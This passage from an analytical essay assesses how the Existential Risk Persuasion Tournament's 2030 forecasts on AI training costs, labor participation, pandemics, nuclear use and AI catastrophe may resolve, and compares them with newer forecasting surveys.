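Recent forecasts are much higher. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will become more competent than any human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. Both forecasts require more of AI than FRI's four criteria do.

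Like the Olympiad question, this one can resolve by 2030 only if the event happens. If nothing has qualified by then, FRI will have learned little about either group, especially if a capable system exists that nobody has tested.

### Training spending

The median forecasts for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2030 were about $100 million for superforecasters and $180 million for experts. If the Metaculus figure of $178 million for the end of 2024 is right, the cost had already passed the superforecasters' median six years before the deadline and had nearly reached the experts' median. In late 2024, Metaculus forecasters' medians for the next three dates in the same series were $379 million, $873 million and at least $1 billion.

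The experts' median will be closer than the superforecasters' for any answer above $140 million. The record has already passed that figure and can't fall, so only the size of the errors is still unknown.

They will probably be large. The superforecasters' forecasts implied spending growth of 6% to 11% a year, and the experts' 6% to 20%, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. At the two ends of Epoch AI's range for past growth, six years from $178 million gives

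- at 34% a year: $178 million × 1.34⁶ ≈ $1.0 billion
- at 91% a year: $178 million × 1.91⁶ ≈ $8.6 billion

Even the lower figure is ten times the superforecasters' median. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, projects that on current trends the largest models of 2030 will require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. The XPT question counts only the computing for one experiment, while a data center can serve many, so the two amounts aren't directly comparable. Still, Epoch's projection suggests that $1 billion is a conservative projection.

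Forecasters who expected much faster growth also underestimated it, though by less. Cotra forecast far higher training costs than the XPT did, but she still underestimated how fast effective computing would grow each year, according to a later analysis that Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes. Effective computing combines spending with cheaper chips, longer training runs and better algorithms.

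### Jobs, pandemics and nuclear weapons

Official statistics should settle the question about labor force participation in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The participation rate is the share of the working-age population that has a job or is looking for one. Someone who loses a job to AI and keeps looking for another still counts, so unemployment could rise sharply before the rate changed. Retirement, education and migration also affect it. A forecast of no change may be difficult to beat, and a small change would be weak evidence about AI's effects.

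The Forecasting Research Institute will also score questions about US spending on computer research and development and the share of the US economy from software and information services. The climate questions cover global temperature, the share of electricity from solar and wind, and the 2030 versions of the hydrogen and air-capture questions. Both groups were too optimistic on the 2024 versions of those last two.

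Superforecasters and experts both gave a median forecast of about two public health emergencies of international concern with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030. The World Health Organization, which declares these emergencies, declared the first in 2009, and three had killed that many people by the time the tournament closed: swine flu, the West African Ebola epidemic and COVID-19. Three in 13 and a half years is a rate of about 1.8 in eight years, so participants may have continued the historical rate. If emergencies arrive independently and average two in the period, there is a 95% chance of between zero and four. Almost any number would therefore be unsurprising, and because the two medians are the same, no result could show that one was more accurate.

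The nuclear question is about the use of a nuclear weapon that causes significant casualties. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. According to Hadshar, superforecasters gave a 0.5% chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill at least 10% of humanity by 2030, and any use that causes significant casualties must be at least as likely. If no country uses one by 2030, a forecaster who said 2% gains very little on one who said 5%, because the odds between them shift by a factor of only 0.98 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.03.

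### What eight-year forecasts can test

The 2024 results covered only one horizon, so they couldn't show whether accuracy lasts over longer ones. The 2030 results will be the first direct test of this for these forecasters.

It may be a weak test. Luck affects both sets of scores, so the correlation between them shrinks twice. If each set has a reliability of 0.3, the value assumed earlier for the 2024 scores, then

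measured correlation = true correlation × √(0.3 × 0.3) = true correlation × 0.3

A true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as 0.18 on average, just short of significance for the 111 people who finished. FRI could therefore find no significant correlation even if forecasters' accuracy persists fairly well.

FRI could also find a link between accuracy in 2024 and accuracy in 2030 that has little to do with general skill. Many topics have questions for both years, which participants answered at the same time with the same information. Someone who didn't know what GPT-4 had cost would forecast too low for both years. To guard against this, FRI could compare accuracy across subjects, for example by checking whether people who did well on the 2024 AI questions also do well on the 2030 climate questions.

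The longer horizon should also be a harder test for the no-change forecast, which fell behind the nuclear specialists between five and ten years in the study by Tetlock and colleagues. If the best XPT participants outperform it at eight years, that would be evidence of a skill that two-year questions couldn't reveal. FRI also plans to check whether people who are accurate at five to eight years hold different views about extinction from those who are less accurate. This would repeat the quartile test with more relevant scores.

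### Why survival to 2030 will say so little

Both groups thought an AI disaster by 2030 was very unlikely. The last column of this table shows how much the odds would shift toward the superforecasters' view if none occurs.

| Event by 2030 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Shift toward superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 0.01% | 0.35% | 1.003 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 1.0002 |

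An observer who trusts the experts and the superforecasters equally would reduce the weight on the experts from 50% to 49.9% if no AI catastrophe happens by 2030. A catastrophe by then would multiply the odds in favor of the experts by 35, but both groups thought one almost impossible.

The experts' estimate of AI catastrophe rises from 0.35% by 2030 to 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100, so about 97% of the risk they saw by 2100 lies after 2030. If no catastrophe has happened by 2030, that will be consistent with their forecast.

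### Do forecasters still underestimate AI?

Newer surveys give a partial answer. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025, about a year ahead:

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
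| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were much better than the XPT's, but they came from a very different group. Half of the participants expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. People who believed this were unlikely to underestimate test scores badly, so their accuracy doesn't show that superforecasters or typical experts have stopped underestimating them.

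Even this group underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey, whose starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many participants also expected revenue only to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion. The XPT's training-cost forecasts had the same two problems, an outdated starting point and too low a growth rate.

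The group also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from "medium" to "high", which it did. Many participants had doubted that models would give people without expertise much help to create such threats. The group correctly expected higher ratings for cybersecurity (a 60% chance) and for models' ability to act on their own (65%), but it overestimated public concern.

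In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched a larger survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). About once a month, it surveys 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, while some XPT questions received answers from only five AI experts.

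In August and September 2025, participants in that wave estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. A solution would be new mathematics, so the question tests forecasts of what AI contributes to research rather than how it scores on benchmarks.

According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster in the fifth wave, from February 2026, expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench in 2028. The median expert expected this in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2033.

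Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to calling these answers bullish. Many respondents thought an early win would mean little, because the score to beat dates from a single exercise in 2024 and many of the questions concern weather, sports and finance, where AI benefits from having more data. Repeated attempts also make a lucky win more likely. If one new system enters every two weeks with a 2% chance of a lucky score, the chance of at least one such score within a year is 41%. The company has an interest in the matter, but these objections are reasonable. They also suggest that superforecasters gave the earliest date partly because they knew how the test worked.

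Participants in these yearly surveys can start again from the latest figures, whereas the XPT's forecasts for 2030 have not changed since October 2022. The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9 after one year. Repeating that error for eight years would make a forecast too low by a factor of 1.9⁸, or about 170. If the yearly errors were equally likely to be too high or too low, they would partly cancel and typically leave the forecast off by a factor of about six. The XPT's training-cost forecasts look more like the first case, because participants assumed slow growth all the way to 2050.
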